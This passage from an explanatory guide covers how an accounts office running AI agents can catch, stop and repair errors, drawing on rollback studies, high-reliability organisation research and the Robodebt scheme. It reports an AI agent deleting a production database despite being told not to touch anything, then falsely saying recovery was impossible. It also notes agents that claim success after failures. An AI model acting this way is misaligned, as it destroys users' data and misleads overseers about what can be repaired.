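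The variation also makes faults harder to diagnose. If the office reruns the Harlow invoice once and the read step gets the name right, the fault may still be there.

### What a restore leaves behind

*Revisable by Design* (2026) treats an agent's beliefs and the changes it has made to the world as separate layers that roll back differently. Results from another system show what happens when a restore covers only one of them.

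AgentRewind saves matching copies of an agent's context and files before each model decision. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier point, and the system restores both copies and adds a note about what went wrong. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, tested the system with GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks, and also tested it with one part removed at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
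|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Files, context and note | 87.8% |
| Context and note, but not files | 43.9% |
| Files and note, but not context | 65.9% |
| Files and context, but no note | 51.2% |

Restoring the context but not the files was worse than never rewinding, probably because the agent lost its memory of changes that were still in the files. The office would create the same problem if it restarted the pay agent halfway through a batch without telling it which payments had gone out. Rewinding without the note was also worse than carrying on, since the agent could make the same mistake again.

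The benefit was smaller on an existing benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where rewinding raised success from 78.7% to 83.1%. Restarting each failed task from scratch lowered success to 70.8%, even though the agent kept notes from earlier attempts. The main test also told agents which requirement they had failed after each submission, so the results are weak evidence about silent errors. AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace, so it can't take back a message or a payment.

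Even a complete restore may leave the cause of the error in place. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. Claude judged from the transcripts that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56 others, it judged that the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated the error. Nobody reran the agents to test these judgements.

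In 34 of the failed runs, the agents or their harness responded to a problem, but none of the responses fully removed the wrong information. A typical agent changed its next action and kept the belief behind it. (Because the study covers only failed runs, it doesn't show how often agents recover.)

If the office restored last month's database, it would lose a month of correct entries. The restore wouldn't withdraw an email telling Harlow Print that its invoice had been paid, and it might not correct the wrong name in the agents' notes, which could be stored separately. For 62 wrong payments, it makes more sense to correct the affected records one by one.

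### When to wait and when to step in

In the recordings that Duan and colleagues studied, agents resolved about half of their errors without outside help. On desktop and browser tasks, they resolved 55% of errors, and the median recovery took two steps. The median was three steps on a separate set of web tasks, though one recovery took 78 steps. If half of the desktop and browser recoveries took no more than two steps, an error that remains after two steps has about a 38% chance of being resolved later. It can therefore make sense to wait briefly before intervening.

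The right waiting time also depends on the model. On tasks where all three tested models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64% of its errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 44%. Recovering from only some errors didn't seem to help much. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they resolved every error, 18% when they resolved some and 21% when they resolved none. Task difficulty may explain part of this gap, because harder tasks make both recovery and completion less likely.

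Duan and colleagues built a program to predict, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. Depending on the model, it identified 59–75% of the errors that would persist, so anyone relying on it would miss at least a quarter of them. They did not test whether acting on the predictions improved results.

If stepping in always works, it is worthwhile when

chance that the error persists × harm if it does > cost of stepping in

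If an error has a 45% chance of persisting and stopping the agent takes £3 of a clerk's time, stopping it is worthwhile when the error would cause more than about £6.70 of harm. A clumsy draft of an internal note would probably cause less than that, while a payment to the wrong firm would cause far more. The agent's next action matters as much as the average chance that an error persists, because an agent that would have noticed its mistake in two steps might send the money in the next one. The office can let an agent continue while its actions are reversible, but should stop it before any action that isn't.

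Intervening has its own risks. Wang and colleagues cite research in which the same intervention rescued some runs and disrupted others. Waiting is a deliberate choice only if somebody knows about the error, and often nobody knows about a silent one.

### Training agents to recover

Agents can also learn to recover. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained four fairly small models on more than 50,000 recordings of failed tool calls, with recoveries written by GPT-5. When a trained agent encounters a failure, PALADIN also finds the most similar of about 55 stored examples and applies the remedy from that example.

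With Gemma-3-12B, one of the models, the agent recovered from 90% of failures, up from 24%. The best competing method reached 76%. The agent falsely claimed success after about 17% of failures, down from 71%, but it took about 3.2 steps per task instead of 2.1.

Without the stored examples, the trained model recovered from only 61% of failures. Much of the gain therefore came from a list of known problems and remedies, which an office could compile without training a model.

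GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the trained agents may partly have learned to produce what GPT-5 scores highly. Most of the failures were also obvious, such as timeouts and error messages. An agent trained this way might handle a failed order lookup well and still accept a lookup that returns the wrong order.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an AI programming agent from Replit deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for entrepreneurs. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that Lemkin had told the agent not to touch anything. Afterwards the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and the data was permanently lost. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

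A Replit spokesperson later told IT Brew that saved checkpoints had reversed the deletion and that the agent had hallucinated its claim. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Replit then made sure the agent searched the company's documentation before answering such questions.

Lemkin got his data back because the checkpoints existed outside the agent and he could use them without its help. If he had believed the agent, he might have spent weeks rebuilding data he still had. Replit's fix should make such bad advice less common, but staff are safer with restore instructions they have tested themselves.

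Vanlightly compares this with a case where a user asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent treated it as a success and destroyed the files one by one by moving them to the nonexistent folder. When the user asked it to undo the move, it looked for the files there. An agent that is wrong about what happened may do more damage if it attempts the repair, so Vanlightly suggests giving the job to people or separate systems.

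*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a design in which an agent can request a rollback and give a reason, but the request itself can't change anything. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that ordinary scripts should make critical changes and save an "undo file" with the original state or the exact reverse operation.

### Checking the repair and restarting

Repairs can introduce errors too, particularly when staff rush. For each of the 62 payments, a clerk should confirm from the bank's ledger and the supplier's own statement that the right firm received the right amount exactly once. The clerk should also check a sample of the invoices that the search ruled out, because any errors among them would mean the search was too narrow.

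Showing that the cause is gone is harder. The original fault affected two invoices in 1,000, so a clerk would have to check about 1,500 new invoices without finding an error to be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen. Replaying the 62 known failures in the test copy is quicker. Each failure needs several runs, because the read step may get a name right by chance. The test should also include other pairs of similar names, in case the fix works only for Harlow.

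The office can then restart with a low hourly cap and have a clerk check every payment to a supplier with a similar name. It should raise the cap over several days and leave the backlog until ordinary invoices are going through correctly.

### A recovery drill

A drill tests whether the office can do all this under pressure. The office should run it in the test copy, with a simulated bank and no warning to staff. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for agents that keep online services running, also introduces faults without notice. It evaluates a repair by whether the service recovers, whether users are better off and whether anything else breaks. Each fault is included only after a trial shows that it causes the intended failure and that the system can recover. This is a sensible precaution for an office too.

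| What to break | What to time | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The read step, so that two invoices a day go to the wrong supplier | From the first alert to the last wrong payment | No wrong payment leaves after the stop, and urgent invoices still go out |
| An agent's notes and a monthly report, using the same wrong name | Until staff have a full list of what the error touched | The list includes every planted payment, the note and the report |
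| The bank's confirmation of a replacement payment | Until staff know whether the money moved | Nobody gets paid twice, and nobody goes unpaid |
| The supplier file, while its usual administrator is away | Until a restored copy is in use | The file matches the original documents, including changes made since the backup |
| The refund, because Harlow Paint refuses to pay | Until a named person takes over | The office records the loss and still pays Harlow Print |

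The tester should count duplicate and missing payments separately, as Sah and colleagues did, because a team that stops everything will make no duplicate payments but may leave many suppliers unpaid. The tester should also have at least one agent report that recovery is impossible, to see whether staff check before believing it.

The measured times then replace the guesses in the exposure formula. If stopping takes two days instead of one, the slow error leaves 64 payments to repair instead of 62, but the faulty model update leaves 150 instead of 100.

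## Organising people to notice and report errors

A recovery drill measures what staff do after an alarm, but on an ordinary day somebody has to raise the alarm first. A clerk who thinks a payment looks odd might not report it, because that would mean interrupting a busy team over what may be nothing. Since the 1980s, researchers have argued about whether an organisation can prevent serious accidents by changing how its people work.

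### Two views of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems will have serious accidents whatever their managers do, because they combine interactive complexity (parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't easily see) with tight coupling (events follow each other too quickly for anyone to step in). A small fault can then set off others while the operators are still acting on a wrong idea of what has happened. Perrow's verdict on Three Mile Island was that "the system caused the accident, not the operators," as quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the debate.

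The accounts office has some interactive complexity, because its shared notes can carry a mistake by the read agent to the match agent a week later. It also has some tight coupling, because it pays within a minute of approval. Perrow would also have doubted that adding checks would solve the problem, since each one makes the system harder to understand and may encourage people to take more risks.

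Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied organisations that seemed to prove him wrong. They ran aircraft carriers, air traffic control, nuclear power plants and electricity grids, all of which were hazardous, yet had very few accidents. Researchers call these high-reliability organisations. In 1999, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld summarised their habits as five principles. The middle column of the table follows the account in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018), and the last column applies each principle to a team that runs AI components.

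| Principle | What the organisations do | What the office could do |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Study near misses, and treat a lack of failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough | Read extra invoices after any month in which nobody reports an error |
| Reluctance to simplify | Bring in people with different training and challenge each other's explanations | Have a clerk, a buyer and a programmer each explain an odd payment before they compare notes |
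| Sensitivity to operations | Keep a small group who know the state of the whole system and ask whether its inputs explain its behaviour | Name one person each day who knows about every model update, new supplier and backlog |
| Commitment to resilience | Practise improvising, with teams formed on the spot | Run a drill that the written recovery plan doesn't cover |
| Deference to expertise | Let anyone raise an alarm and halt operations, and leave decisions to the people who know most | Let a clerk who knows the suppliers hold a payment without asking a manager |

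(Dietterich calls the last principle "under-specification of structures". Weick and Sutcliffe renamed it in later work.)

The third principle would have helped Anthropic and OpenAI in the incidents described earlier, where the relevant information existed but nobody had put it together.

### Do these habits cause the safety?

Researchers picked these organisations because they had good safety records, which makes it hard to tell whether their habits contributed to those records. If 100 identical plants each have a 5% chance of a serious accident every year, about 36 of them will have none in 20 years, just by luck. A researcher who visits only those 36 will find habits they share, such as a morning briefing, but the other 64 may hold briefings too.

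*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) makes this objection and adds that the organisations were unusual in ways that others can't copy. Their staff knew almost everything technical about their work. Their technology was also stable, and aircraft carriers had gone through only a few major changes in nearly 75 years. The researchers who studied the carriers observed them in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without major consequences.

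An office that runs AI components has none of these advantages. Nobody can fully explain why the read step confuses two names, the vendor may replace the model several times a year, and suppliers still expect to be paid. This probably makes some habits harder to transfer than others. Staff need long experience of how a system normally behaves to recognise when it is behaving strangely, and they lose that experience each time the model changes. Recording near misses and letting people stop payments don't depend on that experience.

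Organisations can also easily overstate the priority they give to safety. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA gave its shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station. Managers were saying that safety came first, but employees were being reminded of the schedule. An office would make the same mistake if it asked clerks to speak up about errors while displaying the number of invoices still waiting.

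Leveson and colleagues are equally critical of Perrow. He rated aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining ranks fairly low on his chart but has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems' coupling partly from how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

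Designers can choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that they can correct a mistake before it becomes dangerous. Holding each payment for a few days similarly gives staff time to catch an error before the money is sent. Perrow's two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling, are therefore a good guide to what to redesign, even if his conclusion that accidents are inevitable doesn't follow.

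In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan, who took Perrow's side, collected alarming near misses with nuclear weapons. Leveson and colleagues observe that one could read them as proof of how lucky everyone was or of how well the safeguards worked. A record of what stopped each near miss would help settle this, which a count alone can't do. The safeguards are working if planned checks stopped 45 out of 50, but not if 45 came to nothing only because somebody happened to walk past.

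A reliable system can still be unsafe. Leveson and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant that reliably makes chemicals while poisoning its neighbours. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed although, on their account, every part worked as specified. Unfolding the landing legs produced a brief false signal, as engineers expected, and the software treated it as a landing and shut off the engines. Teams can also fail when everyone does their job as specified, which is one reason to apply STPA to people's jobs as well as to software.

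The best evidence would come from organisations that adopted these practices and then had fewer accidents than similar ones that didn't. In the one case Dietterich mentions, the US Navy introduced high-reliability practices on cruisers with the Aegis automated defence system after one of them, the Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner. He gives no accident figures from before and after the change, so the example shows that the practices can spread but not that they work. Most of them require few resources, and the office can judge them by whether they improve its own detection and stopping times.

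### Who may stop the work

On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this works because the sailor can only send a plane round again, not order it to land. Going round is almost always safe there because there is little other traffic nearby. At a busy airport it is riskier. Pilots who reasonably broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway because they couldn't see the rest of the traffic.

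The office can copy the one-way rule. Anyone may hold a payment or stop the pay step, but restarting it takes two people, at least one of whom has seen the evidence. The harness also has to make stopping safe. If a clerk stops the pay step halfway through a batch, the harness should finish the payment in progress, record which payments have gone out, and then stop.

Staff may hesitate to stop the system because a false alarm costs money, so the office should tell them how much. Suppose an unnecessary one-hour stop costs £100 in staff time. The faulty model update in the earlier example sends out about £11,500 in wrong payments during an hour of normal work. If a stop prevents those payments, stopping at every alarm is worthwhile even if only one alarm in 100 is real. The calculation would be different in a hospital, where stopping a service can harm the people waiting for it, so the person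 who stops the system also needs a tested fallback.

People with the right to stop a process can still judge badly. Leveson and colleagues note that operators who ignored procedures have sometimes prevented accidents and sometimes caused them, and that often no one can tell which until afterwards. This is a reason to let staff halt payments freely but limit how far they can improvise new ways of sending them. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes a similar balance in high-reliability organisations, which leave many decisions to local staff but train everyone in the same goals and attitude to safety.

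### Why a low error count can mean silence

A manager never sees the number of errors a team makes, only the number that reach the log:

errors reported = errors made × share noticed × share of those reported

Suppose one team makes 40 errors a month, notices 30 and reports 27, while another makes 80, notices 40 and reports 8. The second team makes twice as many errors and leaves 72 unreported, compared with 13 for the first, but it looks better in the log because it reports less than a third as many. If a manager praises the second team for its low count, the first team will soon report fewer errors.

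When people report few errors, they may be missing them or noticing them without reporting them. Planted errors can help distinguish the two. Suppose the office plants 20 faulty invoices in a clerk's work. If the clerk holds 17 but reports only five, the clerk notices most of the errors but has some reason not to report them. The form may take ten minutes, or the last report may have led to an argument. If the clerk holds only five and reports all five, the problem is noticing, and a better form won't help.

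Near misses are especially likely to go unreported. A near miss is an error that could have done harm but didn't, either because something stopped it or by luck. A clerk who sees "Harlow Paint" on a Harlow Print invoice will probably correct the name and move on, which takes five seconds and leaves no record. If four clerks each do this three times a week, the read step is making at least 12 such errors a week that its programmers may not know about.

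The harness can record clerks' corrections without a form. When a clerk changes a field, it can save the old value, the new value and the model version, then ask the clerk to click once to indicate whether a check, their own knowledge or chance revealed the error. The team should review these records every week and tell each clerk what changed as a result. It should not use the records in performance reviews, because a clerk who expects a report to count against a colleague will correct the error somewhere the harness doesn't record.

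More reports after such a change are usually a good sign, at least at first. To find out whether errors are increasing, the office needs the random sample of invoices, which doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report.

### Should only reliable organisations use AI?

Dietterich argues that where mistakes could be catastrophic, an AI system and the people around it should together meet the standard of a high-reliability organisation. The AI should monitor its own behaviour, the team's behaviour and its surroundings for anomalies, near misses and side effects. It should also be predictable enough for people to work with, and pass problems to whoever is best able to deal with them.

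Dietterich therefore thinks nobody should deploy AI where the organisation cannot reach that standard. His example is face recognition. At 15 public events, South Wales Police's system correctly identified 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. He thinks the police could still use it safely if a person checked every alarm and someone looked for patterns in the mistakes. But he can't imagine how an officer with a body camera, facing a suspect who may be armed, could do the same.

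This argument doesn't depend on the disputed research. It requires only that somebody has the time and information to deal with a false alarm, and an assessor can check whether they do. The wider rule is harder to apply. If a "high-reliability organisation" means one with a long record of safety, no organisation can qualify before it deploys the system. If the term means one that follows the five principles, the rule relies on habits whose effect is uncertain.

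Dietterich also wants AI to monitor the organisation for complacency, overconfidence and inattention, and to halt operations when it finds them. Some of this is practical, since a harness can easily detect that a clerk has approved 200 invoices at two seconds each. But overconfidence is much harder to measure, and staff who know that software is rating their attitude may become more guarded about what they write down. Measuring their work, such as the time spent on each invoice and the share of planted errors caught, is less likely to discourage them from reporting errors.

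*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies the principles to AI agents themselves, drawing on research into safety-critical organisations for ideas about managing them. It also notes that human organisations invest in their workers' motivation, and here the comparison with agents is weaker. Fear for their careers can keep employees from reporting errors, but this doesn't apply to agents in the same way. Agents also can't raise concerns in informal conversations with colleagues, so programmers have to build a way for them to report uncertainty to a person.

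*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system in which several model calls agree on each small step, and matches its parts to the five principles. Some of the matches are loose. It counts consensus among the models as deference to expertise, but deferring to an expert means letting the one person who knows overrule the others, while a vote lets the majority overrule that person. It also treats dividing a task into small pieces as reluctance to simplify. That can expose errors within a piece, but a model that sees only one piece is less likely to notice that the whole task makes no sense. The paper warns that people may rely too much on a very reliable system, and says that human oversight remains essential.

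*Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) treats human operators as the part of a complex system that can adapt to the unexpected without making the rest less reliable. If that is right, replacing most of the clerks would save money day to day but remove much of the office's ability to recover when something goes wrong.

### Robodebt: an error that many people noticed

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, it ran from July 2015 to November 2019. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, later investigated it. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the preface and overview of the commission's findings.

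The error was in how the system averaged income. A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's data gave only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. If the tax and benefit records differed and the person didn't explain why, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights. It then raised a debt for each fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit paid.

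Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads her A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, at A$500 each. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 (an invented rule), she would appear to have been overpaid A$200 in each of her 13 fortnights without work. The system would demand A$2,600 that she didn't owe. Comparing her yearly income with the tax record wouldn't reveal the error, because the total is right.

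The Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the scheme, had compared these records for years, but had used differences only to choose about 20,000 cases a year for an officer to review. The officer could contact the person and the employer. The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three past years, and the expected savings depended on keeping officers out of the process. People had to disprove debts that were up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

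In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact with the department. Some of the others had moved and never received the letter. When people didn't respond, the system used the average. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online version of the scheme.

There were warnings before the first debt and throughout the scheme.

| When | Who gave the warning | What happened next |
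|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy | The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and said no change in the law was needed |
| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a DHS compliance officer | The scheme continued |
| December 2016 | The tax office, a national welfare council and the press | DHS paused the online system in January 2017, then resumed it |
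| Over several years | Members of the tribunal that heard appeals | DHS corrected the individual cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors | Nobody completed or acted on their draft advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser | The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November |

Taylor told her supervisor and a help desk that staff were "being asked to commit a fraudulent act", as The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts. Her warnings went unheeded, and she retired in 2017, according to The Canberra Times. Other staff told the commission in anonymous submissions that they and their managers had known the debts were illegal. Johnson (2023) reports that they withheld their names because they feared repercussions. Anonymous claims are hard to test, but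 people who still felt unable to give their names years later had probably not felt free to object at the time.

An outside check also failed. In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme. DSS supplied a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort, but at first left out the 2014 advice against it. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 advice but falsely said that DHS had since changed the process. The Ombudsman's April report accepted that the system followed the law, and ministers cited the report for years as proof.

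The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had intentionally misled DSS officers during the preparation of the 2015 proposal. It concluded that the other four people it investigated had not engaged in corrupt conduct. An auditor who sees only the documents managers choose to hand over can end up helping to hide an error, so auditors should be able to take invoices and logs directly from the system.

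The tribunal's decisions are the closest parallel to ordinary error recovery. In each one, the tribunal told DHS that an average alone couldn't prove a person's debt. DHS fixed that person's case by finding other evidence, but kept relying on averages alone for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt had little chance of learning about them.

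In May 2020 the government announced it would refund repaid debts and cancel the rest. It returned A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion. Refunds could not undo all the harm, as the press had reported by January 2017 on families who received debt notices at Christmas and on a young man's suicide.

In the exposure formula, the time to detection was close to zero, because government lawyers had identified the problem before the scheme began. The time to stop was more than four years. The commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017, nearly three years before it did. Better monitoring would have changed little, since the people who could have stopped the scheme already had several warnings.

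SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that a later inquiry found 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. One breach was creating a culture that prevented people from properly raising problems with the scheme.

### What carries over to AI components

Robodebt used a fixed rule, so the same records always produced the same debt, and anyone with the payslips could show that the debt was wrong. A learned model's mistakes are often harder to demonstrate. If a clerk reports that a model took the wrong name from an invoice, a programmer who reruns the invoice may get the right name and close the complaint. Taylor had stronger evidence than that clerk would have, but it was not enough to get Robodebt corrected.

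Political pressure and dishonesty did much to keep the scheme going, and an accounts office may have neither. But an honest office could still repeat some of the mistakes. It could take a supplier's silence as proof that a payment was right. It could remove the clerks who used to notice errors, because the savings depended on their leaving. It could also refund each wrong payment when a supplier complained, without asking how many others there were.

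The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which concern how people who notice a problem can reach those able to act on it. It recommended that Services Australia, the successor to DHS, consult front-line staff on new programmes and set up a process for reviewing and answering their feedback. It also recommended that senior staff spend some time in front-line jobs. Where the government automates decisions, the Commission said people should have a clear way to seek a review, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules.

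One of the commission's narrower recommendations, made after the 2018 draft advice stalled, was that officials should either complete such a draft within three months or record their decision not to, with reasons. The office could usefully apply a similar rule to warnings about its AI components, giving a named person a week to fix the problem or explain in writing why the system should keep running. If they did neither, the warning would go to someone more senior. This wouldn't stop a determined cover-up, but it would make warnings harder to forget.

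### Questions for an assessor

Someone judging whether an organisation can recover from errors should ask about particular people and dates, because a written policy can promise almost anything.

The assessor should ask the most junior person on duty who may stop the system, then watch that person stop it in the test copy. If the clerk has to find a manager first, the time spent finding one counts towards the time to stop. The assessor can also ask who can restart the system or overrule a hold, and whether that person is responsible for meeting the payment deadline.

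An assessor should ask what happened to the last person who stopped the system. The answer should include a name, and the assessor should talk to that person alone. A false alarm reveals more than a justified stop, because it is easy to thank someone who turned out to be right. If nobody has ever stopped the system, the assessor can ask when someone last considered it and what changed their mind.

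The assessor can check whether the organisation records near misses by asking for the last ten and looking at who reported them, what stopped each error and what changed afterwards. Comparing the log with the corrections clerks made in the same week will show how many near misses the log leaves out. The oldest unanswered warning is also worth reading.

The assessor can test whether staff can still do the work by hand by giving a clerk 40 ordinary invoices to process without the AI components. At six minutes each, this takes four hours. A few of the invoices should come from suppliers with similar names, and the assessor should count the errors as well as the invoices finished. The office should run this test before the system fails, because it may find that the only person who can do the job is about to retire.
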